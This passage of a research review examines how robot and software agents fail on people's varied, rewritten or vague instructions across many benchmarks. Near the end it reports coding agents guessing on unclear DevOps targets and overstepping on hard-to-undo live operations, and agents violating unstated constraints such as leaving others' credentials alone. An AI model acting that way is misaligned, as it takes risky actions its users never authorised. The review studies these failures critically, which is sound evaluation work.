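| Claude 3 Opus, not tuned | simple | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3 Opus, not tuned | regular | 0.86 | 0.25 |
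| GPT-4o, not tuned | simple | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o, not tuned | regular | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| One human annotator | simple | – | 0.98 |
| One human annotator | regular | – | 0.76 |

Perfect scores on templates are a very poor guide here to performance on people's sentences. Two models with almost the same template score on simple boards ended up 52 points apart when tested on these sentences. Claude 3 and GPT-4o had not been trained on the templates and had only a few examples in the prompt, but they still lost between 39 and 69 points, so training on templates can't be the whole cause of the gap. People's sentences were harder to turn into an exact arrangement. Even a person who spent about 30 hours on the 260 boards got roughly a quarter of the regular ones wrong.

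Tuning on both kinds of board raised Llama's score on instructions written by people to 0.78 for simple boards, but only to 0.15 for regular ones. Human and template instructions were close in meaning for simple boards, with a median embedding similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for regular boards.

The researchers then tested the tuned models on TidyBot, an unrelated set of human-written instructions for tidying a house. On its unseen portion, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved from 0.82 to 0.95 after tuning on the boards, but the 7B version fell from 0.55 to zero. Training on templates can evidently destroy a skill the model already had, and testing only on the original task would not reveal this.

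### Current robot models

Most robot models of the last two years are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce the robot's movements directly. Developers usually build them on a pretrained vision-language model, partly in the hope that they will understand ordinary speech.

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested this on π0, one of the better-known models, using 12 simulated tabletop tasks. They showed acquaintances videos of the completed tasks and asked how they would request each one from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. The 37 submissions came from people aged 11 to 85 who never saw the benchmark's instructions. They contained 363 distinct sentences, which the researchers kept verbatim, including typos.

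π0 succeeded 36.1% of the time with the benchmark's instructions and 23.0% with people's. The first figure rests on a single sentence per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain, as Watts and Cui acknowledge. The direction is believable, though, and this version of π0 had already trained on rephrased instructions, which was supposed to reduce the problem.

Watts and Cui also searched for the best phrasing of each task. With the benchmark's instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks with nouns missing from its training instructions than on tasks with familiar nouns. With the best phrasings, the difference shrank to 3 points. Most of the difference therefore came from how the instructions described the new objects, rather than from an inability to handle them.

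A success rate counts both fumbling the right task and completing the wrong one as failures. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) examined a policy trained on English and machine-translated Greek. When a different writer reworded the instructions, success fell by 2.4 to 6.6 points in English and 14.4 to 30.8 in Greek. In the English failures, the robot attempted the right task and missed, but in 82% of the Greek failures, it successfully did something else in the scene. Someone who asked for a cup to be moved might prefer a robot that drops it to one that moves a different object.

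### Which sentences cause the failures

Most of these studies change several things about a sentence at once, but more controlled experiments help to roughly separate four sources of failure.

Pretraining on text helps most with unknown words, because a model that represents "cup" and "mug" similarly can transfer what it learned about one to the other. When a synonym replaced the name of the movable object, Hill and colleagues' averaged-BERT agent still scored 0.94, while the agent that learned whole words from templates fell to 0.48. But text alone can't teach an agent what an unfamiliar kind of object looks like, as Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*.

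Robot models still have trouble with ordinary synonyms. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's success rate by 19 points and that of its successor, π0.5, by 56 points. On one task, π0.5 turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success rate by 44 points. Watts and Cui found these pairs by searching for large differences, so they show how much one word can matter but don't measure the effect of a typical change.

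**New sentence structure.** There is less evidence on sentence structure, since people who rearrange a sentence usually change its words too. Szot and colleagues' household robot lost only seven points when the researchers reordered nouns and swapped verbs for synonyms, which suggests that structure alone is a fairly mild problem. Verbs can still cause trouble for a robot model that has memorized particular phrases. In one of Watts and Cui's tests, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time with "fire up the stove" and 6% with "turn on the stove", though most people would consider "turn on" more normal.

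A template in the construction game gives coordinates, such as "Place a blue washer in the 2nd row, 2nd column". The person who described the same board instead placed the washer in relation to another structure, writing "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge". To follow that instruction, the model has to remember where it put the bridge and work out which cell is meant, and one mistake can shift everything that comes after it. On regular boards, the main types of error with people's sentences were ambiguous references and hierarchical instructions, which describe a structure in terms of larger parts. With template instructions, the most common error was using the wrong element.

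Descriptions can also fail because the model has learned to associate a word with a movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this by rearranging objects that the models had seen in training. GR00T-N1.6 went for the right object every time when the instruction gave its position, but only 5% of the time when it gave its colour. In training, "red" had always been paired with a downward movement, so the robot moved down even when the red object was at the top. Extra description therefore doesn't reliably help. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

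**Several steps in one sentence.** Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human–VLA Communication Gap*, asked participants to watch demonstrations and write what they would tell another person to do. As the tasks grew longer, people compressed more. To measure this, Xu and Wu break each task into K events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and count the number J of separate manipulations that the sentence describes. The decomposition ratio is

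δ = J / K

Suppose the robot has to put a banana and an apple in a bowl, so K = 2. The instruction "Put the banana in the bowl, then put the apple in the bowl" has δ = 1, while "Put the fruit in the bowl" has δ = ½. The shorter instruction specifies all six components (two actions, two objects and two destinations) but names only four directly, because the robot has to look at the scene to identify "the fruit".

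Xu and Wu found that robot models performed comparatively well when they had to identify objects from the scene. They did much worse when they had to work out the separate steps, or when part of the task was missing from the sentence. References were a major problem in the construction game, but a regular board repeats the same pieces many times, while a robot's camera often shows only one object that fits the description. Xu and Wu's study is also a less direct test of what people wrote, because they used a language model to write the robots' instructions, following patterns from the participants' instructions.

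The robots were unreliable even when the instructions spelled out every step. They did better when given those steps one at a time than all together, so some of the failures on long requests come from carrying out the steps rather than understanding them.

### Whether pretraining has closed the gap

Pretraining has narrowed the gap considerably but hasn't closed it, at least for robots. In the putting task, the 2020 agent that learned whole words from its templates lost 63 points on people's sentences, and the best BERT agent lost 28. EMMA, with a much larger pretrained model, lost 14 on a different set of tasks. These numbers aren't a trend, because the tasks and sentences changed between studies. The construction results come from models that are several generations old, and current language models might do much better.

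For robot models, the difficulty seems to lie in turning language into movement. Watts and Cui had Claude Fable 5, a far more capable language model than anything inside π0, rewrite each of the 363 sentences before the robot received it. Rewriting with only a generic rule raised success from 23% to about 25%. Adding a list of rules that earlier trials had shown to suit π0, such as keeping "plate" instead of "dish", raised it to about 28%. A language model can interpret a request correctly and still choose words the robot doesn't respond to. Generic rewriting even lowered success on the benchmark's own instructions, from 36.1% to 30.5% averaged over three language models.

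Another remedy is to train on more varied sentences. In *From Intention to Execution* (2025), rewording the action in one task reduced a tuned π0's success rate from 0.36 to 0.11. A version trained on rephrased instructions did better with both wordings, but its success rate still fell by about a third, from 0.50 to 0.33. *LangGap* (2026) reports that targeted training can raise success on a single task from 0% to 90%, but that learning becomes much harder as the number of tasks increases.

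Robot models also differ widely in how well they handle rewording. When *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) reworded the names of objects, π0.5 stayed within 5 points of its original success rate, while SmolVLA, a smaller model, lost at least 50 points. Across the models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on one set of paraphrased instructions ranged from 51% to 82%. Yet π0.5, which looks robust in the first of these tests, almost never recognized the hot plate. An average over rewordings can hide a few common phrases that fail nearly every time, so it seems sensible to report results for the worst phrasings as well.

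### Goals outside the script

In all of these tests, the experimenter chose the goals and the writers supplied only the words. The 180 distinct words in Hill and colleagues' putting task describe 20 goals (ten objects, each on a bed or a tray), and Watts and Cui's 363 sentences describe 12. Writers could not ask for anything else, such as washing the cup in the first study or stopping the robot in the second. Presence coverage of the goals is 100% by construction, so even a wording gap of zero would not show how the agent handles requests outside the script.

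The success check also uses the original goal, even when the written instruction describes something else. If a worker mistakes a flag for cardboard and writes "Find the cardboard", the agent has to lift the flag to succeed. An agent that looks for cardboard fails, although a person who wanted cardboard would have been satisfied. The writers never judge the result, and in the construction game they can't correct a misunderstanding, because each test consists of one instruction and one attempt.

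People who describe a goal they have just been shown may also word it differently from people who want something done. This bias depends on how the researchers collect the sentences. The measured gap therefore applies to one group of writers describing a fixed list of goals.

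## Tests on machine-rewritten instructions and simulated users

Instructions written by people take time to collect, and each writer changes the vocabulary, structure and amount of detail all at once. A rule or a language model can quickly rewrite thousands of instructions, and the researcher can choose what changes. However, the new sentences still come from a generator rather than people. Such a test can show that an agent fails when its instructions change in a certain way, but not how often people's instructions differ in that way.

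### Rules that recombine familiar words

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, used rules to write instructions for simulated robot arms that handle coloured blocks, balls and bowls. They wanted scenes in which a robot can't guess its task from the camera image, and they measure this with the scene entropy

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s)

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t|s) is the share of those that show task t. A scene with one task has 0 bits of entropy, and one with 16 equally common tasks has 4 bits. RoboFollow averages 3.78 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally common tasks per scene. LIBERO, a popular set of robot tasks, averages 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two.

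The tests have four levels, which are not strictly in order of difficulty:

| Level | Layout | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | as in training | as in training | "rightmost cube" |
| L1 | objects swapped | as in training | "rightmost cube", now in a new place |
| L2 | as in training | new combination of familiar words | "red cube", for the same cube |
| L3 | objects swapped | new combination of familiar words | both changes |

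Only L2 isolates wording. The robot has practised every movement the tests require, so an unfamiliar action can't explain a failure.

An intent score measures whether the robot chooses the right object, place, route or logical branch at each stage, even if it then fumbles. An execution score measures whether it completes the stage. A fifth of the marks depend on what the robot does at the end, including whether it stops once it has finished.

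Guo and colleagues trained nine robot models on 3,750 demonstrations of 75 tasks. These are the intent scores, in per cent, for π0 and π0.5:

| Scene | Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| Spatial relations | π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Object properties | π0 | 95.6 | 77.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| Object properties | π0.5 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
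| Routes and orientation | π0 | 96.3 | 69.8 | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| Routes and orientation | π0.5 | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Logic | π0 | 84.1 | 26.5 | 36.6 | 23.2 |
| Logic | π0.5 | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 |

Both models were nearly perfect at L0 in the first two scenes. The steepest fall, from 98.2% to zero, came at L1, where the instructions are the same as in training, so wording did not cause it. π0 had probably learned to reach for a fixed spot when given the instruction "the block to the right of the red ball", and kept reaching there after the ball had moved.

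New wording alone also lowered performance. Averaged over the four scenes, intent fell from 92% at L0 to 39% at L2 for π0.5, and from 94% to 27% for π0. In one test of routes, "avoid passing over the red slab" became "pass over the green slab", which means the same route by the benchmark's convention. None of the nine models completed more than 2% of attempts on this scene's L2 tests, although several had completed over 90% at L0. A person who didn't know the convention might also read the two sentences as different requests, so this result probably exaggerates the effect of new wording.

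π0.5 does use its instructions. When the researchers left them blank, its average intent score over all scenes and levels dropped from 55.7% to 12.3%. It seems to treat them as labels for tasks it has practised, rather than as descriptions it can take apart. Training on more phrasings of each task didn't solve this. In a smaller experiment on object properties, going from one phrasing to three and then five gave L2 scores of 32%, 38% and 32%, though L3 improved from 42% to 53%.

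Guo and colleagues also ran a pilot on a real robot. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with eight instructions from training, and in 6 of 40 with eight held-out instructions. They warn that the two sets were not matched. Four of the training instructions asked the robot to pick something up and four to stack objects, while six of the held-out instructions involved picking up and two stacking. Picking up was easier, so this difference should have favoured the held-out set, but individual objects may also differ in difficulty.

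All six held-out successes came from attempts at "the blue cube" or "the larger blue object", which are probably the same object. In one failed attempt at the red cube, the robot reached for the blue one, so some of the six successes could have occurred because the robot tends to reach for the blue cube.

### Searching for instructions that fail

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, let a model choose the words and search for ones that cause trouble. (Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures.) They gave GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a brief label such as "turn_off_light", and asked for instructions that a user might give but that would challenge the robot. The robot then tried them, and the ones that failed went back into the prompt as examples for the next round. In each round, the researchers drew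 five sets of instructions and kept the most diverse. The aim is to choose feasible instructions c₁ to c_N that minimize

Σ R(π, cᵢ) − Div(c₁, …, c_N)

where R is the success rate of robot model π on an instruction and Div is the diversity of the set.

| Robot model | Test | Original instructions | Red-team instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser | CALVIN | 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser | RLBench | 79% | 3% |
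| OpenVLA | picking up a Coke can | 76% | 31% |

The RLBench and Coke can figures come from the first round, before GPT-4o received any feedback about failures, so its first attempts at varied wording were enough to lower success on those tests. Simply asking it to rephrase the CALVIN instructions reduced success to about 67%. Instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered GR-1's success, so the weaknesses were not specific to one model.

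RLBench's training instructions come from templates and CALVIN's from crowdworkers. Karnik and colleagues suggest that this is why performance fell much more steeply on RLBench. This is reasonable, but the two benchmarks also have different tasks. A better test would be to train the same robot on the same tasks with each kind of instruction.

The failures on CALVIN often involved extra steps, adverbs or rare words. "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself" never succeeded, and "Find the light source and suppress its glow" succeeded 9% of the time. OpenVLA's failures had no clear pattern. It succeeded on "Approach the table, locate the soda can, and lift it carefully" but not on "Approach the table, extend your arm, and gently lift the can".

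Few people would ask a robot to suppress a light's glow. GPT-4o had to write instructions that a user might give and that would make the robot fail, but the feedback rewarded only the failures. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how the robot would do with ordinary users, although the instructions that it failed on could still be useful for training.

A model that writes instructions can also get the task wrong. "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" is listed among the worst instructions for the task of pushing something into the drawer, but the discussion describes it as a request to open the drawer. If the list is right, a robot that followed the instruction exactly would have failed the check for that task.

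### Bug reports rewritten as chat

For coding agents, researchers have logs of real requests to imitate. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) used patterns from developers' conversations with coding assistants to turn formal issue reports into requests like those a user would type. Kim and colleagues point out that its rewrites change several properties of a request at once, so one can't tell which property caused a change in performance.

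Their own procedure separates content from style. A language model assigns each sentence of a report to a category, such as the observed failure or the steps to reproduce it. The researchers can then drop whole categories and, as a separate step, have the model rewrite what remains in a casual style. This let them trace most of the drop in success to missing information. Averaged over the seven models, success fell by about 9 points for bug fixes and under 4 for feature requests.

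The rewritten prompts vary less in style than the real ones. The rewriting model aims for the most common style in the logs on each of four dimensions, such as formality and sentence type. About 87% of the real prompts were casual and 51% contained commands, so a rewriter that always aims for a casual command leaves out many ordinary requests. Human reviewers and a second model checked that the rewrites had the target style and kept the technical content, but these checks don't restore the variety.

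### Simulated customers and real ones

A rewritten instruction is still a single message, so an agent can't ask about missing details as it could with a person. Many benchmarks therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person giving instructions. In τ-bench, a widely used customer service benchmark, this model receives a description of what a customer wants, such as a flight from New York to Seattle, and chats with the agent. The agent can look up information and change records in a database, and a program checks the database's final state.

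Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on all 165 tasks, then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, when most general-purpose language models played the customer.

The conversations differed too. For GPT-4o as the customer, the shares of turns with each feature were:

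| Feature of the customer's turn | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changes approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Zhou and colleagues counted these features by matching words and patterns, so the percentages are approximate. Simulated customers also tended to give names and order numbers at the start, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained more than simulated customers did. The researchers conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents.

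A simulator can have a realistic success rate without behaving like a person. Four models tuned to imitate users all gave lower success rates than people did, which the researchers attribute to difficulty following the role. A similar model that followed the role slightly better might match the human rate by coincidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore average six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-5 scored 72.4, barely above the much older GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

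Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined how the errors vary with the task and the customer. They also found that results depended on which model simulated the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, success on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. For the comparison with people, they picked 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five simulated conversations succeeded, from none to all five. The simulated success rate over the 18 tasks was therefore 50% by construction.

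With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. That looks close to 50%, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. To prevent this, Seshadri and colleagues calculate

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

where wᵢ is the share of human conversations at difficulty level i and the other terms are success rates at that level. The result was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, people managed 39.0%.

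Chance explains part of the error on the hardest tasks. A task can fail five times in a row through bad luck, so its success rate will tend to be above zero in later conversations, whoever plays the customer. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks that failed all five times would later succeed about 14% of the time. The same calculation gives 57% for the tasks with a 60% success rate, so chance explains very little of the error on those. But each level has only three tasks.

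The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A single simulated customer gives one success rate for everyone, which here would have been roughly right on average for the first group but over 10 points too high for the second.

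### Why role-play complicates the comparison

The people in both studies also followed a script. They acted out errands written for the benchmark, so their words were elicited instructions, and they had no stake in the outcome. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%.

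Some of these human failures reflect real life, where people are vague or misunderstand a question. But a participant might also skip an item on someone else's shopping list, and the check would count this as a failure even if the agent did everything the participant asked. A person who wanted the item would be less likely to forget it. The human success rates may therefore underestimate how often real customers would succeed, and so overstate the simulators' advantage. This objection applies less to the differences in politeness and length, though people may well be more impatient when the money is their own.

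Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably work. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had some success by limiting politeness, which reduced the error for groups where the error had been large.

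Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank in the same order with people, the simulated comparison is more credible. This seems a sensible compromise, since a simulator that raises every agent's score by 10 points is still useful for choosing between agents, but not for predicting how many customers will get what they want.

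### Procedures missing from customer-service tasks

Even a perfectly realistic simulated customer can only ask for what the task description contains. Keren and colleagues argue that writing the customer's story first, then working out which tools the agent needs, produces a narrow range of procedures. Their method, TASTE, starts from the sequence of tools instead. It extends τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench that adds telecoms support.

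TASTE learns which tools can plausibly follow one another. A language model labels sample sequences as plausible or implausible, and the program counts short runs of tools in each group. When it extends a sequence, it favours tools with a high value of

S⁺(tool | preceding tools) / S⁻(tool | preceding tools)^λ

where S⁺ and S⁻ are a tool's smoothed frequencies in plausible and implausible sequences, and λ sets how much the implausible ones count. Changing a reservation after cancelling it would get a low value, for example. From 2,000 sequences, the program selects 50 or 114, depending on the domain, that represent different clusters.

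Gemini-3-Flash's success rate fell from 0.82–0.94 on τ²-bench to 0.28–0.61 on the new, more varied tasks. The fall can't all be due to unfamiliar procedures, because after building each task, TASTE also makes the simulated customer vaguer and less cooperative and adds misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. Isolating the effect of the procedures would require scores on the tasks before these changes.

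Keren and colleagues justify the more difficult simulated customers by saying that real requests are ambiguous, change over time and are sometimes adversarial. Even if that is true, a model told to be difficult may not be difficult in the ways people are, as the failed attempt to make GPT-5-mini more human suggests.

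## Instructions that leave out details or can be read in several ways

A simulated customer can be as vague as its prompt requires, but it is always given a complete description of what the customer wants, which an agent can recover by asking the right questions. Many real requests come from people who haven't decided every detail of what they want. For example, someone who wants the bedroom light "a little dimmer" probably hasn't chosen a percentage.

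An automatic check needs an exact value, so the task writer has to choose one before the agent starts. If an instruction is underspecified, meaning that it omits something needed to determine a single correct outcome, the writer can drop the instruction, add the missing number, or keep the vague wording and check the result against a number the agent never sees. Most scripted sets use one of the first two options, so their instructions are more complete than the ones people give.

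### What people leave out

The simplest gap is an ambiguous reference. In *AmbiK*, a dataset of instructions for a kitchen robot, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) note that "Pick up the cup" is clear in a room with one cup but unclear in a room with several. An instruction can also leave out a quantity. In an example dialogue from *Don't Copy the Teacher* (2022), one person wants coffee in a clean mug, and the other has to ask "How many do I need?"

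Some instructions leave out a requirement because the speaker thinks it is obvious. Few people who ask for a salad add that the vegetables should be washed. Ivanova and colleagues argue that a robot shouldn't ask whether to wash them, so anyone who wants them unwashed has to say so.

Other people only hint at a goal. Most listeners would take "It's too bright in here" as a request to do something about the lights. The speaker's situation can show what an instruction leaves out. In an example from *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024), a person in rubber gloves at the kitchen sink who asks for a cup probably means the dirty one in the living room, while someone who asks for a cup at the bathroom sink probably means a clean one.

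An instruction's meaning may also depend on earlier conversation. After "Bring me the ceramic cup", an instruction to put the cup on the kitchen table clearly refers to the ceramic one. AmbiK leaves out earlier conversation so that such instructions stay ambiguous. This makes methods easier to compare but removes one of the main ways people resolve ambiguity.

Finally, some requests are impossible. Szot and colleagues' task generator filtered these out, and so did ALFRED's, according to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022). Impossible requests are still fairly easy to script because they have a clear right answer, which is for the agent to report that it can't do what the person asked, and why.

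*World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SynthDCB, a benchmark of simulated homes, cars and phones. Of its 2,560 test tasks, 170 are impossible and 101 are partly impossible, for example because the device doesn't exist or a fan has no humidity setting. GPT-6 Astra handled 89% of the fully impossible tasks correctly and GPT-5.6 Terra 64%, although Terra had a slightly higher success rate over the whole test (82.6% against 82.0%). An agent's overall success rate evidently doesn't reliably predict whether it will recognize a request it can't fulfil.

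### One request in eight styles

SynthDCB also offers an unusually clean test of vagueness. Its task generator uses the devices in a simulated world to produce a template instruction, a hidden target and a reference plan, then runs the plan to check that it reaches the target. A language model then rewrites the instruction in seven other styles. Automated checks ensure that rewrites in six of these styles keep the required devices, numbers and conditions. Rewrites in the seventh style, called implicit, may omit them.

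Zhu and colleagues ran nine models on 314 tasks in all eight styles. The table's last two columns give success rates, and the average is an unweighted mean over the nine models.

| Style | Example | Average | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | For Bedroom Lamp 1, set brightness to 20%. | 44.1% | 81.2% |
| Direct | Set the bedroom lamp's brightness to 20%. | 45.3% | 81.5% |
| Concise | Bedroom lamp: brightness 20%. | 44.4% | 80.3% |
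| Polite | Please set the brightness of bedroom lamp to 20%. | 44.1% | 80.6% |
| Conversational | Could you dim the bedroom lamp to 20%? | 42.5% | 77.4% |
| Colloquial | Turn that bedroom light down to 20%, will ya? | 40.5% | 71.3% |
| Distracting | That bedroom lamp looks old-fashioned. Could you dim it to 20%? | 41.7% | 74.8% |
| Implicit | Make the bedroom light a little dimmer. | 24.0% | 44.9% |

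The averages are low partly because two very small models succeeded about 2% of the time in every style. Direct wording did best, but its lead over the template is small enough to be due to chance. Colloquial wording lowered Astra's success rate by 10 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 14, although the numbers were still in the sentence. The rewriting rules allow small shifts of meaning in this style, which may explain part of these drops.

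The implicit style lowered Astra's success by 36.3 points, partly because of how the tasks are checked. Suppose a lamp is at 50% and someone asks for it to be a little dimmer. If the agent reads the current brightness and sets the lamp to 40%, most people would be satisfied, but the task counts as failed because the hidden target is still 20%. An agent that cut the brightness to 20% would pass, though the person might well complain. The agent can't find the target by checking the room, and it can't ask for it either, because SynthDCB has tools for reading states, changing settings, submitting answers and reporting impossible requests, but none for asking the user a question.

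Some implicit instructions are fairer than this. The examples that Zhu and colleagues gave the rewriting model fall into roughly three groups. Some lose nothing compared with the template, such as "How hot is the kitchen right now?" Others omit a detail that the agent can look up. For example, "Let's get the stair lighting how Kate likes it" omits the light level, but Kate's preference is saved. The rest omit a detail that the agent cannot recover, as when "Brighten up all the living rooms" replaces a target range of 780 to 820. A failure in either of the first two groups is the agent's fault, but a failure in the third is very little evidence about the agent.

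Zhu and colleagues' other measures suggest that both kinds of failure occurred. The share of list items that Astra reported correctly in its answers fell from 98.5% to 85.3%. On tasks that involve saved preferences, Qwen3.5-27B passed the check for using them 86.5% of the time with templates and 18.9% with implicit instructions. It seems to have looked up the preferences mainly when the instruction mentioned them, although a good assistant would do so either way.

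Astra's accuracy on individual device settings dropped by only 22.8 points, from about 98%. Success falls faster than accuracy because tasks often have several requirements and the agent must meet them all. If a task has three settings and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 94% of the time. At 75% per setting, that falls to 42%. A person who asked for three changes and got two would be partly satisfied, but the task counts as a failure, just as it would if the agent had made none of the changes.

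One could separate the two causes by rescoring the same runs with a check that accepts any reasonable dimming. SynthDCB's checks already support ranges and inequalities, so the hidden 20% is not technically necessary.

### Robots that can ask, or watch

An agent that can't work out a missing detail from its surroundings has to get it from the person. *TEACh* (2021) recorded how people do this. In more than 3,000 sessions, one participant, the Commander, saw the details of a household chore and the location of every object. The other, the Follower, moved around a simulated house and could ask questions. The two communicated in written English. Although the researchers chose the chores, the Follower's questions are more natural than most elicited language because the Follower lacked the information.

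Much of this disappears when the sessions become a test. In one of the three TEACh benchmarks, the agent receives the complete dialogue before carrying out the chore. It reads both "How many do I need?" and the answer, "One", so it never has to notice that the number was missing. In another, software plays both roles, so the agents do have to exchange information. Rule-based agents completed about 24% of those tasks, and most of their failures came from planning rather than conversation.

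In *DialFRED*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) let the agent ask questions itself. They collected 53,000 questions and answers about household tasks, trained a model to ask questions, and used a program with full knowledge of the task to answer them. Asking the right questions significantly improved performance. The experiment doesn't measure how much the questions would burden a person, who might tire of them or not know the answer.

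AmbiK tests whether a robot can tell when to ask for clarification. It contains 1,000 pairs of instructions that differ only in one detail, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or "a mug". AmbiK labels each ambiguous instruction as a question of preference (42% of the pairs), common sense (42.5%) or safety (15.5%). A robot should ask about preferences but should usually resolve questions of common sense and safety by itself, for example by choosing a microwave-safe plate.

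Three of the five methods that Ivanova and colleagues tested use conformal prediction. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a score. The method keeps the actions that score above a threshold, which is set on example tasks so that the right action is kept with a chosen probability. The robot performs the remaining action if there is only one, and asks a question if there are several.

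The methods did badly. Each combination of method and model tended to ask about everything or about nothing. No conformal method kept more options for the ambiguous instruction than for its clear version in even half the pairs. The success rates are out of date, because the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, but the results expose a scoring problem that still applies. Under AmbiK's labels, the robot should ask a question for only 420 of the 2,000 instructions. A robot that never asked would therefore make the right decision 79% of the time, and one that always asked, 21%. Ivanova and colleagues report each type of instruction separately, so a robot can't appear to have good judgment just by never asking.

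An agent can also resolve an ambiguity by watching the person instead of asking a question. In Min and colleagues' tasks, the agent first explores a house. A simulated person then says something like "Bring me a mug. I will be in the bathroom" and walks off. The agent should fetch the mug right away if the house has only one bathroom. If there are several, it should follow the person long enough to see which one they enter.

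| Planner | Success when the destination is clear | Success when it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner (GPT-4o) | 15% | 75% |
| Prompter (GPT-3.5) | 4% | 65% |

These figures assume perfect vision and grasping. Both planners did much better on the ambiguous tasks because they usually decided that they lacked evidence and followed the person, even when only one destination was possible. Min and colleagues count a clear task as failed if the agent follows for more than 50 time steps, since needless following makes a robot less useful. That seems right in principle, but someone who got their mug slightly late might not call it a failure, so the 15% depends heavily on the limit. In ambiguous tasks, Reasoner often stopped following too early. The sentences come from templates, so the test covers the use of context but not people's own wording.

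### The price of a question

Asking is worthwhile if a wrong guess would cost more, on average, than the interruption. Write p for the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L for the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c for the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

pL > c

Suppose answering a question takes the user 10 seconds. If a robot is choosing between two equally likely mugs and fetching the wrong one wastes 15 seconds, the expected loss pL is 7.5 seconds, so the robot should pick one without asking. Deleting the wrong database would lose eight hours of work. Even if the agent is 99% sure which database the user means, pL is nearly five minutes, so it should ask.

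Coding agents don't seem to give much weight to the damage a wrong guess could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 DevOps tasks (deploying and running software). When the target of an operation was unclear, the agents guessed instead of confirming. They were barely more careful when a mistake could do more damage, and they overstepped most often on the live operations that are hardest to undo.

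In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined which missing details do the most harm. They wrote six underspecified versions of each of 48 office and command-line tasks, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, one task originally required a line count, but its ambiguous version requires only a suitable summary. They ran five models on all versions in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input), for 20,160 runs in total.

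Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 points compared with the full instructions. Unclear context mainly made the agents work longer, using 66,600 more tokens per run on average. Unclear constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73.0 points. Checking only the final result could easily miss these violations, because the agent still delivers what the user wanted.

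As with the dimmed lamp, though, the check enforces requirements that the instruction left out. Huang and colleagues count a run as non-compliant if the agent breaks a rule it was never given. A careful coworker would guess some of these rules, such as leaving other people's credentials alone, and breaking them is a real failure. Others may be arbitrary from the agent's point of view, and the 73 points include both kinds.

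The agents could ask questions but got no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated what a reply would have been worth. They replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average result of the same agent on the fully specified task. The estimated gain is

gain = (share of runs with a question) × (success with full instructions − observed success in those runs)
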